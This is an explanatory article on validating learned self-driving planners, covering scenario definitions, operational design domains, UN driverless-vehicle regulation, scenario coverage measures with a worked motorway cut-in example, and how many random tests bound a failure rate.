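# Scenario coverage and out-of-distribution failure in validating learned self-driving planners

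## What a learned planner does and what a scenario is

The planner of a self-driving car is the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers can write its rules by hand, or they can train a neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from examples, on many hours of human driving. A planner trained this way is called a learned planner. It usually works with a trajectory forecaster, a second model that predicts where other road users will move.

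Validating such a planner means gathering evidence that it drives safely in its intended conditions. A reviewer can read hand-written rules line by line but can learn little from reading a network's parameters, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. No set of tests contains every arrangement of road and traffic that the car will meet. The main worry is out-of-distribution failure, in which a scene differs from the training data and the forecaster or planner does worse than its earlier scores suggested.

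### One moment at a crossroads

Suppose a car under test is about to go straight through a crossroads while another car approaches from the opposite side. *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from ASAM, a standards body for automotive simulation and testing, calls the car under test the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's perception software uses readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners to list the position, heading, speed and size of each nearby road user, and places these road users on a map of lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights.

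The forecaster works from that list and map. If the oncoming car's lane allows both driving straight on and turning left, the car's past motion could be followed by either, and the left turn would cross the ego vehicle's path. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that a forecaster therefore has to return several possible paths with a probability for each. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) compared several forecasters of this type in *Closing the Loop*. Each received one second of past motion, sampled ten times a second, and the map within 100 metres. Each returned six candidate paths for the next six seconds.

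How the planner uses the six candidates depends on its design. One of the two planners in the same experiments considered only the most probable path of each road user. If the forecaster assigns 60 per cent to "straight on" and 40 per cent to "left turn", such a planner prepares for the first and relies on replanning if the forecast changes. The other planner kept a separate plan for each of several futures but required all the plans to begin identically, so that the car could delay choosing between them until the oncoming driver's intention became clear. A controller then converts the chosen path into steering and acceleration, and the whole process repeats a tenth of a second later.

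Both of those planners compute the path by solving an optimisation problem, with penalties for jerky motion and for straying from the route. A learned planner replaces the optimisation with a trained network. Its training data need little labelling by hand, because the recordings already show what happened next. The forecaster receives the traffic up to some moment, and training adjusts its settings until its predicted paths lie close to those the road users then took. The planner learns the same way from the path the human driver took, which is called imitation learning. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) released nuPlan for this purpose, with 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Humans drove throughout, because a planner trained on partly automated driving may copy the automation's faults.

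Imitation has a weakness even on familiar roads, because a recording shows only one of the valid choices. At an unprotected turn, for example, a good driver might wait, creep forward or go. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that training a network to match the recorded path penalises the valid alternatives and does not teach the network how to choose among safe options once the car has left that path.

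Some systems do not separate the forecaster from the planner. PilotNet, a network from 2016, turned a front-camera image directly into a steering command. UniAD, from 2023, has recognisable stages for detection, forecasting and planning, but its designers trained them together to optimise the final path. Engineers call both end-to-end systems. This design affects validation because a tester can score a separate forecaster on its own, whereas a failure inside a jointly trained network can be hard to trace to any one part.

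### Scenes, scenarios and the operating domain

Testers need to record what happened at the crossroads so that others can run it again. The basic unit is the scene. FAME's *Scene* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated-driving terms, defines a scene as a snapshot of all the entities present and the relations between them. A scenario describes how a situation develops over time through a series of scenes.

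*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the three levels of detail that the field still uses, and illustrated them with one example. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, which suits experts discussing hazards. In the example, a car is driving behind a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, on a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, such as a lane width of 3.5 to 3.75 metres, a curve radius of 900 to 3,000 metres, and a gap of 20 to 100 metres. It can also state conditions, such as that the truck must be ahead of the car, and probabilities for the values within each range. A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter, for example a lane width of 3.6 metres, a curve radius of 1,200 metres and a gap of 45 metres. Only a concrete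 scenario can be run as a test, and because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario yields infinitely many concrete ones. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with criteria for passing and failing, a definition it takes from the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) found that practitioners use "concrete" both for a complete course of events, second by second, and for the starting conditions alone. A recording is concrete in the first sense, but a test of a planner can be concrete only in its starting conditions, because the planner determines part of what follows. Two versions of a planner that start from the same 45-metre gap may be in quite different scenes five seconds later.

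The scenarios worth testing depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the makers designed the system. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* describes, as examples, a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system restricted to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. The truck in the curve falls within the motorway system's domain unless it is raining. Once a team has written down the domain, it can assess coverage, the share of those conditions that its tests or recordings contain.

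### Open loop, closed loop and the distance scores

In open-loop testing, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the tester measures how far it is from the path the human driver took. The proposal doesn't affect the next input, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the ego vehicle follows the planner's decisions, so each decision changes the later inputs. The other road users may replay their recorded motion or react to the ego vehicle.

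Forecasters mostly face open-loop tests, and two scores dominate. The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the K predicted paths, averaged over all time steps. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, uses the last time step only. Take K = 2 and three time steps. Forecast A misses the true position by 1, 2 and 3 metres, and forecast B by 2, 5 and 8 metres:

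minADE = min{(1 + 2 + 3)/3, (2 + 5 + 8)/3} = min{2, 5} = 2 metres

minFDE = min{3, 8} = 3 metres

Neither line contains a probability. If the forecaster had given the good path A a 5 per cent chance and the bad path B a 95 per cent chance, neither score would change, but a planner that considers only the most probable path would have acted on B.

Studies disagree about how well open-loop scores predict driving performance. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that a planner with low displacement error may still drive unsafely once its choices take effect, but *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a close link. The researchers in the 2025 study trained one family of models at increasing sizes and turned them into planners. Failures in closed-loop simulation fell along a regular curve as training computation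 increased, much as open-loop errors did. They note that the studies that found a weak link had compared different models with one another. This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. When Bouzidi and colleagues cut one forecaster's parameters by 86 per cent, its open-loop error on familiar data rose slightly, yet the planner that kept several plans collided in 2 per cent of scenes instead of 8. That is weak evidence, because with 50 scenes the difference is one collision against four. A falling open-loop error is a reasonable sign of progress within one design, but comparing open-loop errors is a poor way to choose between designs.

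### What familiar recordings leave untested

Developers commonly hold back part of their recordings as a test set. A good score on it shows that the model has not just memorised its training examples. But the held-back clips come from the same cities, sensors and months as the rest, so whatever is rare in the training data is just as rare in the test set. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 clips, a planner that fails it every time loses only about a hundredth of a percentage point on its test score. Bouzidi and colleagues add that most scenes in nuPlan and many similar datasets are close to trivial, with cars standing still or moving at constant speed. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) write in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that every dataset, however large, is a narrow snapshot of real behaviour.

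Scenes can depart from that snapshot in three ways, and each calls for a different test.

New surroundings, such as another city, a different sensor or other driving customs, are the easiest change to recognise. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four nuPlan cities, scoring it from 0 to 1. In closed-loop tests with reacting traffic, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The open-loop scores fell further, from 0.91 in Las Vegas to 0.57 in Boston and 0.28 in Singapore. The comparison includes no planner trained in the other cities, so some of the decline may reflect harder streets rather than unfamiliar ones.

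New combinations of familiar elements are harder to spot, because nothing in the scene looks strange. A planner may have met thousands of cyclists, parked vans and oncoming buses without ever meeting all three together on a street too narrow for overtaking. Such combinations are also too numerous for any collection of recordings to cover well. If the truck in the curve is described by five parameters, and each parameter's range is divided into ten steps, there are 100,000 combinations. A thousand recordings could include every step of every parameter a hundred times and still contain at most 1 per cent of them. Many of the missing combinations will be harmless, since a network can often interpolate between neighbours, but those that change what the car ought to do are dangerous.

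The car's own errors create the remaining kind of novelty. Human drivers seldom drift half a metre out of their lane, so recordings show few recoveries from such a drift. A planner that makes a small mistake can therefore end up in a position that is rare in its training data, make a worse choice there, and drift further. In nuPlan's first results, the learned planner UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop, while a simple rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30. In closed loop, with the other road users replaying their recordings, the rule scored 0.73 and UrbanDriver 0.68. The open-loop and closed-loop scores combine different measures, so the change in ranking is more informative than UrbanDriver's drop from 0.90 to 0.68. UrbanDriver's training had already included artificially disturbed examples to counter this problem. Two years later, Guan and colleagues still described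 imitation as necessary but insufficient, for the same reason.

A single test often mixes these kinds. Bouzidi and colleagues trained the forecaster Wayformer on four datasets. Its minADE with six paths was 0.50 metres on held-back data from those datasets. The error rose slightly, to 0.57 metres, on nuPlan, which the model had never seen, and much more, to 0.87 metres, during closed-loop runs of 50 nuPlan scenes chosen for close interaction between road users. They attribute the last increase mainly to the harder scenes and think the planner's behaviour may have contributed.

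### A crossroads turned by 90 degrees

Two scenes can differ in position or orientation and still present the same driving problem. If a crossroads is rotated by 90 degrees, along with all its lanes, signals and traffic, the right path is the original path rotated by 90 degrees. Moving the whole scene a kilometre east doesn't change the problem either. The problem depends on the relative configuration of the road users and the road, which stays the same when the whole scene is rotated or moved.

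An ordinary network that works in map coordinates has no such guarantee. It may handle the junction well from the south but badly from the west if most of its training examples came from the south. One common remedy is to change each scene's coordinates before the network receives it. Bouzidi and colleagues, for example, centred and rotated every scene on the road user whose path they wanted to predict. Designers can also build the symmetry into the network, so that rotating the input always rotates the output. This property is called equivariance.

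Rotational symmetry makes only rotated copies of a known scene familiar to a planner. Rotation cannot turn Las Vegas traffic into Singapore traffic, because switching from right-hand to left-hand driving requires a mirror image. It also cannot add a cyclist to a scene that had none, so new combinations of road users remain unfamiliar.

A team validating a planner first describes the operational design domain and measures how much of it the recordings and tests cover. It then works out how many tests are enough, stress-tests the forecaster with unfamiliar scenes, and simulates the planner in traffic that reacts to it. Where the problem has structure, such as symmetry, the team can use it to avoid redundant tests. After release, the team monitors the cars on the road for remaining gaps, some of which lead to recalls.

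## Describing the operating domain and measuring how much of it the tests cover

A manufacturer has to convince an approval authority and its own engineers that it has tested a self-driving car enough. The international rules for doing so are new. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for everything that does the driving, including the planner.

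GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulatory documents, lists the two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The GTR belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

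### What the approval authority asks for

The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January 2026 draft of the GTR, this description covers geographic limits, road types, road conditions and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic the car will meet.

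The manufacturer also presents a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. As part of this argument, the manufacturer must describe how it selects scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions that the ADS will encounter", according to UNECE's *ADS*, a proposed correction to the draft guidance from the UN commission that hosts WP.29.

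Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. The draft's requirements are general; for example, the system's driving must not cause a collision. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

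One reason for this choice is legal, since the same framework has to suit countries that approve cars before sale and countries that do not. Another is technical, since any fixed list of tests would be a tiny sample of the possible concrete scenarios, and a developer could train a planner until it passed the list without making it safer anywhere else. Monitoring is meant to catch what the manufacturer's selection missed. Under the draft that Sidley describes, the manufacturer must investigate safety-relevant events on the road, report them to the authorities and use them to revise its list of hazards.

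Because of this flexibility, two authorities may accept quite different amounts of evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road-safety regulator that the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also warned that a safety case without independent assessment could become a documentation exercise. The same concern applies to coverage, because a manufacturer that chooses the scenarios, categories and measure can choose ones that give a high score.

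Officials are drafting guidance that would narrow this discretion. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the behaviours the car must be capable of, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, as well as by how these four depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of the four can document coverage robustly alone. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, would let the authority name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. The authority could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges of earlier tests, inside the declared domain, at its edge or beyond it. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposes the same for the authority's own confirmatory tests, which may run in simulation. WP.29 may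 adopt the finished guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles are somewhat more prescriptive. They set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses them. Work on a second phase of the UN rules has begun. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summaries of papers from an October 2026 meeting, a British paper identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. A Japanese paper proposes considering specific requirements for end-to-end systems, partly because their behaviour is hard to reproduce.

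### Turning the domain into a list of attributes

To measure coverage, a team has to break the operating domain into attributes, such as road type, lighting and rain, and give each attribute a set of values. A description such as "motorways in ordinary weather" is too vague to measure against. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy of these attributes, and ISO 34504 provides matching tags for scenarios. ISO 34505, published in 2025, deals with evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them.

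Experts can disagree about what belongs on the list. In May 2026 the UN's experts discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals. According to UNECE, an annex to the regulation already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a wider definition would oblige a car to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

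Any list of operating conditions will omit some relevant ones. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a component failure, classifies scenarios by whether the team knows of them and whether the car behaves safely in them. Engineers can work directly on the known unsafe scenarios, but nobody has yet identified the "unknown unsafe" ones. Validation under the standard aims to make this unknown group acceptably small, partly by searching for such scenarios so that they become known. A coverage score helps with that search when it shows that the tests have missed a listed condition, but it doesn't account for conditions missing from the list.

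A car's declared operating domain may also differ from the conditions it meets on the road. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* that a car must cope with the conditions it actually meets, which the standards call the target operational domain, and not only those it was designed for. A motorway system designed for dry roads, for example, will eventually encounter rain. Tests confined to the declared domain give no evidence of how the system will behave then, which is a good argument for the tests outside that domain that SAE and the European Commission propose.

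### Where the scenarios come from

Experts can write a list of scenarios from experience. DGITM (2023), a directorate of the French transport ministry, says a scenario may be included because it represents a whole family of scenarios, is very dangerous despite being rare, or is a standard exercise in driving lessons. Authorities can easily read and discuss such a list, and DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) describes the scenario-based approach as central to risk analysis for automated transport. But the list contains only scenarios the experts thought of, and it usually lacks their frequencies. DGITM (2023) asks how judging a car on a few selected scenarios can be consistent with a risk calculation over all events.

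Recorded driving supplies scenario frequencies and realistic motion, but few examples of rare events. The highD dataset, which drones filmed at six places on German motorways, contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. De Gelder and colleagues found 102,308 scenarios in it in which a car follows another at steady speed, but only 819 in which a car merges between two others. The recordings also show only people reacting to other people, so they contain none of the situations that a self-driving car's hesitation might create.

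Crash records focus on dangerous cases, but they contain few of them. SHRP2, a dataset that the European Commission used in 2026 to test safety indicators, contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These are failures of human drivers, with causes such as tiredness and phone use. A learned planner may fail in situations that no human finds difficult, such as encountering a lorry loaded with traffic lights, and crash records will rarely include these.

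Software can also generate scenarios, either by sampling parameter values or by searching for the values at which the planner does worst. It can produce combinations that nobody has recorded, but it can vary only the parameters that someone has supplied. Many of the combinations will be implausible, so a team has to decide which of the resulting failures matter.

A team has good reason to combine the four sources, since they miss different things. Recordings can show what is common, expert lists and crash records add dangerous cases that the recordings lack, and generation fills in the values between them.

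### Do the recordings cover the domain?

De Gelder and colleagues developed measures for the stage when a team collects scenarios from recordings. Their work, supported by the EU-funded research project SUNRISE, is meant to help with approvals under the UN's approach, which combines simulation, track tests and road tests.

Type I coverage concerns whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operating domain. Type II coverage concerns whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. They can miss relevant events because software that looks only for cut-ins and overtaking will discard everything else.

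For type I they count scenario categories and tags. A category describes a situation in words, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle". A tag adds a detail, such as a vehicle alongside in the left lane. The score is

Coverage_tag(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. The team chooses n, the number of examples it wants of each pairing. Taking the minimum prevents a plentiful pairing from making up for a scarce one. Suppose there are two tags and two categories, n is 10, and the four counts are 40, 10, 25 and 2. The score is then (10 + 10 + 10 + 2)/40, or 80 per cent.

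De Gelder and colleagues applied this to HighD, treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. That gave 109,986 short recordings, in which their software found about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. The 18 tags described the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles. With n = 10, coverage was 100 per cent.

With n = 100, the published counts still give an average coverage of 97 per cent, but some pairings occur in very few scenarios. The ego vehicle changes lane ahead of a vehicle in the neighbouring lane in 2,156 scenarios, and a surrounding vehicle changes lane to the right in only 12 of these. A team would do better to check the smallest counts than the overall percentage.

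A second limitation is that each tag applies to the whole scenario rather than to a particular vehicle. A cut-in tagged "slower" might contain a slow lorry in another lane while the car cutting in is faster than the ego vehicle. Full tag coverage therefore does not guarantee even one example of a slow car cutting in.

For type II the simplest measure counts moments in time:

Coverage_time(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of time steps)

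Here M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at time t. With n = 1, the score is the share of the recording with at least one scenario under way. HighD scored about 75 per cent. In the remaining quarter, no vehicle near the ego vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the score to 100 per cent.

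The other two measures count road users. Let A be the set of relevant ones, for instance all vehicles that come within 50 metres of the ego vehicle, and let B be the set of those that take part in at least one scenario. Then

Coverage_actor = |A ∩ B| / |A|

which is the share of relevant road users that appear in some scenario. A vehicle might be close to the ego vehicle for ten seconds and take part in a scenario only once it is far away. The last measure allows for this by checking each moment:

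Coverage_actor-time = (1/|A|) × Σ_a [(1/|T_a|) × Σ_t min(1, K(a, t))]

T_a is the set of moments at which road user a is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include it at time t. If a vehicle is relevant for ten seconds and at least one scenario includes it for six of those seconds, it contributes 0.6 to the average.

On HighD, actor coverage was 100 per cent for vehicles ahead in the same lane within 10 metres, but incomplete at 15 metres. The vehicles not covered were those in front of the car that the ego vehicle was following, which are close by in a traffic jam. Such a vehicle can matter a good deal because it becomes the obstacle as soon as the car in between changes lane. Coverage fell substantially when the measure included neighbouring lanes. It fell again when the measure included vehicles behind, because only one of the ten categories has a main participant that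 may stay behind the ego vehicle throughout.

These results are useful mainly as a guide to what is missing, because the scores are easy to inflate. Two very broad categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would give complete time coverage, and false detections of scenarios also raise the score. The two types of coverage also conflict, because adding rare categories to describe more of the recording leaves fewer examples for each tag. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of suitable thresholds to future work. They did not run a driving system on the scenarios, so the study does not show whether better coverage would have exposed more failures.

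### A car cuts in

Once a team has a category, it needs concrete tests. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a motorway when a slower car moves into its lane just ahead. The team describes this cut-in with six parameters.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Ego speed | 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 km/h |
| Relative speed (how much slower the other car is) | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 m |
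| Duration of the cut-in | 2, 3, 4, 5 s |
| Road curvature | straight, 3,000 m radius, 900 m radius |
| Weather | dry, light rain, fog, heavy rain |

There are 5 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 7,200 combinations. Parameter-grid coverage is the share of them that the team has tested.

Now give the planner a fault. It starts to brake half a second after the other car has entered the lane. If the other car holds its speed, the ego vehicle avoids a collision only if it can brake at

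a = v² / (2(g − vt))

where v is the relative speed in metres per second, g the gap and t the delay. For a gap of 15 metres and a relative speed of 40 km/h, which is 11.1 metres per second, the required braking is 6.5 m/s². Assume that the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² on a dry road or in fog, 7 in light rain and 5 in heavy rain. The car then stops closing in time in every kind of weather except heavy rain. With a gap of 20 metres it would need only 4.3 m/s², and with a relative speed of 30 km/h only 3.2, so both of those cases are safe even in heavy rain.

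The collision therefore happens only when the shortest gap, the highest relative speed and heavy rain occur together. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would have avoided it if the forecaster had predicted the cut-in and the planner had begun braking within a tenth of a second. The other three parameters make no difference in this simple model, so the fault affects 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 of the 7,200 combinations, or one in 120.

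Running the entire grid would find it, and 7,200 runs are feasible in simulation. But ten more parameters with five values each would multiply that number by almost ten million. Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of runs. It includes every pair of values from any two parameters at least once. The reasoning is that most faults depend on one or two conditions.

The cut-in has 301 such pairs, and each test contains 15 of them. At least 30 tests are necessary, because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of a gap with an ego speed and each test contains only one of those. Thirty tests are also enough to cover all 301 pairs. If the values of each parameter are numbered from 0, the first 25 tests combine each gap g from 0 to 4 with each ego speed e from 0 to 4, and use relative speed e + g, duration e + 2g, weather e + 3g and curvature e + 4g, all modulo 5. The last five tests use the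 sixth gap and give all the other parameters the same number, with one test for each number from 0 to 4. Where a parameter has no value with the required number, the test uses its first value.

The resulting set includes each pair of values that the fault needs, but in three separate tests:

| Ego speed | Relative speed | Gap | Weather | Braking needed | Braking available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
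| 130 km/h | 40 km/h | 15 m | dry | 6.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | safe |
| 110 km/h | 30 km/h | 15 m | heavy rain | 3.2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | safe |
| 90 km/h | 40 km/h | 30 m | heavy rain | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | safe |
| not in the set | 40 km/h | 15 m | heavy rain | 6.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | collision |

The planner passes all 30 tests, and pairwise coverage is 100 per cent, but the tests miss the dangerous combination. Another pairwise set of 30 would probably miss it too, because there are 120 combinations of gap, relative speed and weather, and any 30 tests miss at least 90 of them. If the team numbers the values at random before constructing the set, the set has a 25 per cent chance of including the dangerous combination, only slightly better than the 22 per cent chance for 30 tests drawn at random from the grid. Pairwise testing has a larger advantage when a fault depends only on one particular gap and one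 particular relative speed. It is certain to include that pair, whereas 30 random tests have a 64 per cent chance.

A test set that includes every combination of three values would be certain to expose the fault in heavy rain, but it needs at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 tests. The choice between pairs and triples depends on how many conditions the team expects a fault to involve, and for a learned planner there is little basis for assuming that the number is two. A sensible compromise is to require triples among physically linked parameters, such as gap, relative speed and road grip, and pairs among the rest.

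The example also shows that a coverage percentage means little without a definition of what is counted. The same 30 tests cover 100 per cent of single values and pairs, at most 34 per cent of triples and 0.4 per cent of the grid.

### Counting manoeuvres, arrangements and rules

Testers of a learned planner have to measure coverage by counting the situations they test. For decades, software engineers have often counted the lines or branches of a program that their tests execute, which is more useful for hand-written programs because they take different branches in different situations. A typical neural network carries out much the same calculations on every input, so a single test may execute nearly all of its code.

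Alexander, Hawkins and Rae argued in 2015 that a measure of situation coverage should be a percentage and that 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. De Gelder and colleagues use these two conditions to rule out several popular measures. Kilometres driven have no upper limit, and nobody knows how many failures exist, so neither distance driven nor the number of failures found can be expressed as a percentage.

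Manoeuvre-sequence coverage measures how many different orders of events the tests include, such as another car overtaking, cutting in and then braking. The order can matter more than any single parameter value, because a cut-in followed by hard braking is a different problem from a cut-in followed by acceleration. The cut-in grid does not vary this order. A measure from Hartjen and others (2020), reviewed by de Gelder and colleagues, counts the distinct sequences in recorded data, but it cannot give a percentage because the total number of possible sequences is unknown. A team can calculate a percentage if it sets a maximum sequence length. For example, three choices of speed change and three of lane change make nine manoeuvres, which give 729 sequences of three steps, although some of them will be impossible. The team can also plot how often new sequences still appear as the recordings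 grow.

Graph-based coverage counts arrangements of road users. The tester represents each road user and lane as a node and each relation between them, such as "ahead of" or "in the same lane as", as a link, then counts the different graphs in the tests. Eight of the tags in the HighD study mark positions around the ego vehicle, such as front left or rear right. If each position is either occupied or empty, there are 2⁸ = 256 arrangements. Full tag coverage requires each position to be occupied in some scenarios of each category, which a few arrangements could satisfy. Counting arrangements would show whether the tests include the one in which a car cuts in while vehicles on both sides and close behind leave the ego vehicle no way out. However, the number of possible arrangements doubles with each added position, and the graphs omit distances and speeds unless the tester adds them to the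 links.

Specification-based coverage starts from the rules that the car must obey, which corresponds to the fourth item in the European Commission's proposal. Take the rule "after a cut-in, restore a safe gap within five seconds". A planner trivially satisfies this rule in any test without a cut-in. The tester therefore counts a rule as covered only if its condition arose during a test, and may also require a test close to the limit, such as one where the planner needs nearly the full five seconds. This connects each test to a requirement that an authority can check, but it offers no protection against dangerous situations for which nobody has written a rule.

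Each of these measures misses something that another one records, which supports the Commission's footnote against relying on any single item. For the cut-in, a team could use the grid for speeds and distances, a short list of sequences for what the other car does next, and a count of arrangements for the surrounding traffic.

### Coverage of the training data

The same counts can be applied to the examples a planner learned from, which adds information that was not needed for testing hand-written rules. HighD contains 2,992 cut-ins. If each fell into a different cell of the grid, they would fill 42 per cent of the 7,200 cells. The actual share would be far lower because drivers favour certain speeds and gaps.

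The planner may still handle an empty cell well, but only by generalising. A team with a limited number of tests therefore has reason to run more of them on cells that are in the operating domain but have no training data, especially cells at the corners of the grid, which have training examples on only one side.

Training coverage also affects how much a passed test shows. If the team finds the collision in heavy rain, adds that exact scenario to the training data and reruns the test, a pass may show only that the network has learned this one case. The team needs new tests in the same region that it has kept out of training, such as one with a gap of 16 metres or a relative speed of 38 km/h.

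### How a full score can mislead

Suppose the team runs all 7,200 cut-ins and the planner passes every one. Grid coverage is 100 per cent, but the vehicle cutting in was always a car. A motorcycle is narrower, and the perception software may detect it later. If the team adds vehicle type (car, lorry or motorcycle) as a seventh parameter, the grid grows to 21,600 combinations and the same tests cover only 33 per cent of it, although the planner is as safe as before. The grid also omits the compass direction of the road, which matters only if rotating the whole scene changes how the planner drives.

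The HighD result has the same limitation. None of its 18 tags concerns weather, light or road shape, so the score would still have been 100 per cent if every vehicle had driven on a straight road in sunshine. De Gelder and colleagues expect a real application to need considerably more tags and categories than they used. They also distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns details missing from the data. The coverage score could be high even if the sensors failed to record some vehicles.

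The choice of ranges can also hide a fault. In heavy rain and at a relative speed of 40 km/h, the faulty planner collides whenever the gap is shorter than about 18 metres. If the team had set the shortest gap at 20 metres, it could have run the whole grid without a collision. Recorded data can help the team check such a limit by showing how often real drivers cut in at less than 20 metres. An authority with the powers SAE proposes could ask for tests at shorter gaps.

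A team could test whether higher coverage finds more failures by giving the same planner several equally large sets of tests with different coverage and counting the distinct faults each set exposes. The sets have to be the same size because a larger set usually has higher coverage and finds more faults simply by containing more tests. Until a team has such results for its own planner, a low coverage score is more informative than a high one. A low score identifies conditions within the domain for which there is no evidence, whereas a high score depends on a list of attributes that may omit the one that matters.

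## Deciding how many tests are enough

Coverage scores help a team find what its tests have left out, but the team also has to decide when to stop testing. That decision depends on whether the tests include every kind of situation the car will meet and on how often the car will fail in use. A planner can do well on one and badly on the other. It might pass one test of every kind and still fail in one cut-in out of a hundred, because a single cut-in test would probably miss the fault. Another planner might fail very rarely overall but have no experience of level crossings, which are too uncommon on its routes to affect its average failure rate.

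According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the safety standard ISO 21448 requires a team to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

### Putting a limit on the failure rate

Suppose a team draws encounters at random from the traffic in the operating domain and runs each one as a test. An encounter is one meeting with other road users, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing the road. If the planner fails in a share p of all encounters, it passes a random test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the n at which such a run of passes would be no more than 5 per cent likely:

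(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956. When p is small, n is close to 3/p. If the planner passes all 29,956 tests, the team can state with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. This means that a planner that fails at or above that rate would pass them all at most 5 times in 100, not that this particular planner has a 95 per cent probability of being below that rate.

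The formula contains no scenario parameters, so adding ten would have multiplied the cut-in grid by almost ten million but left the number of random tests at 29,956. The team is estimating a single proportion and doesn't need to test every combination, just as a pollster needs about the same sample in a small country as in a large one. However, the result describes only the average over all traffic. A planner that always fails in a situation occurring once in 50,000 encounters has a 55 per cent chance of passing all 29,956 tests.

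Good planners can also fail this examination. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, passes only 22 per cent of the time. A planner needs a rate of about 1 in 100,000 to have a 74 per cent chance of passing. The team can reduce the risk of rejecting a good planner by allowing some failures, but this takes more tests, about 47,400 for one failure or 63,000 for two. It has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing, because if it keeps adding tests until the planner passes, a bad planner gets several chances.

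A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters may also be far too lenient. If a car has ten encounters an hour, that limit permits a failure every 1,000 hours. That rate might be tolerable for needlessly hard braking, but not for collisions that injure people.
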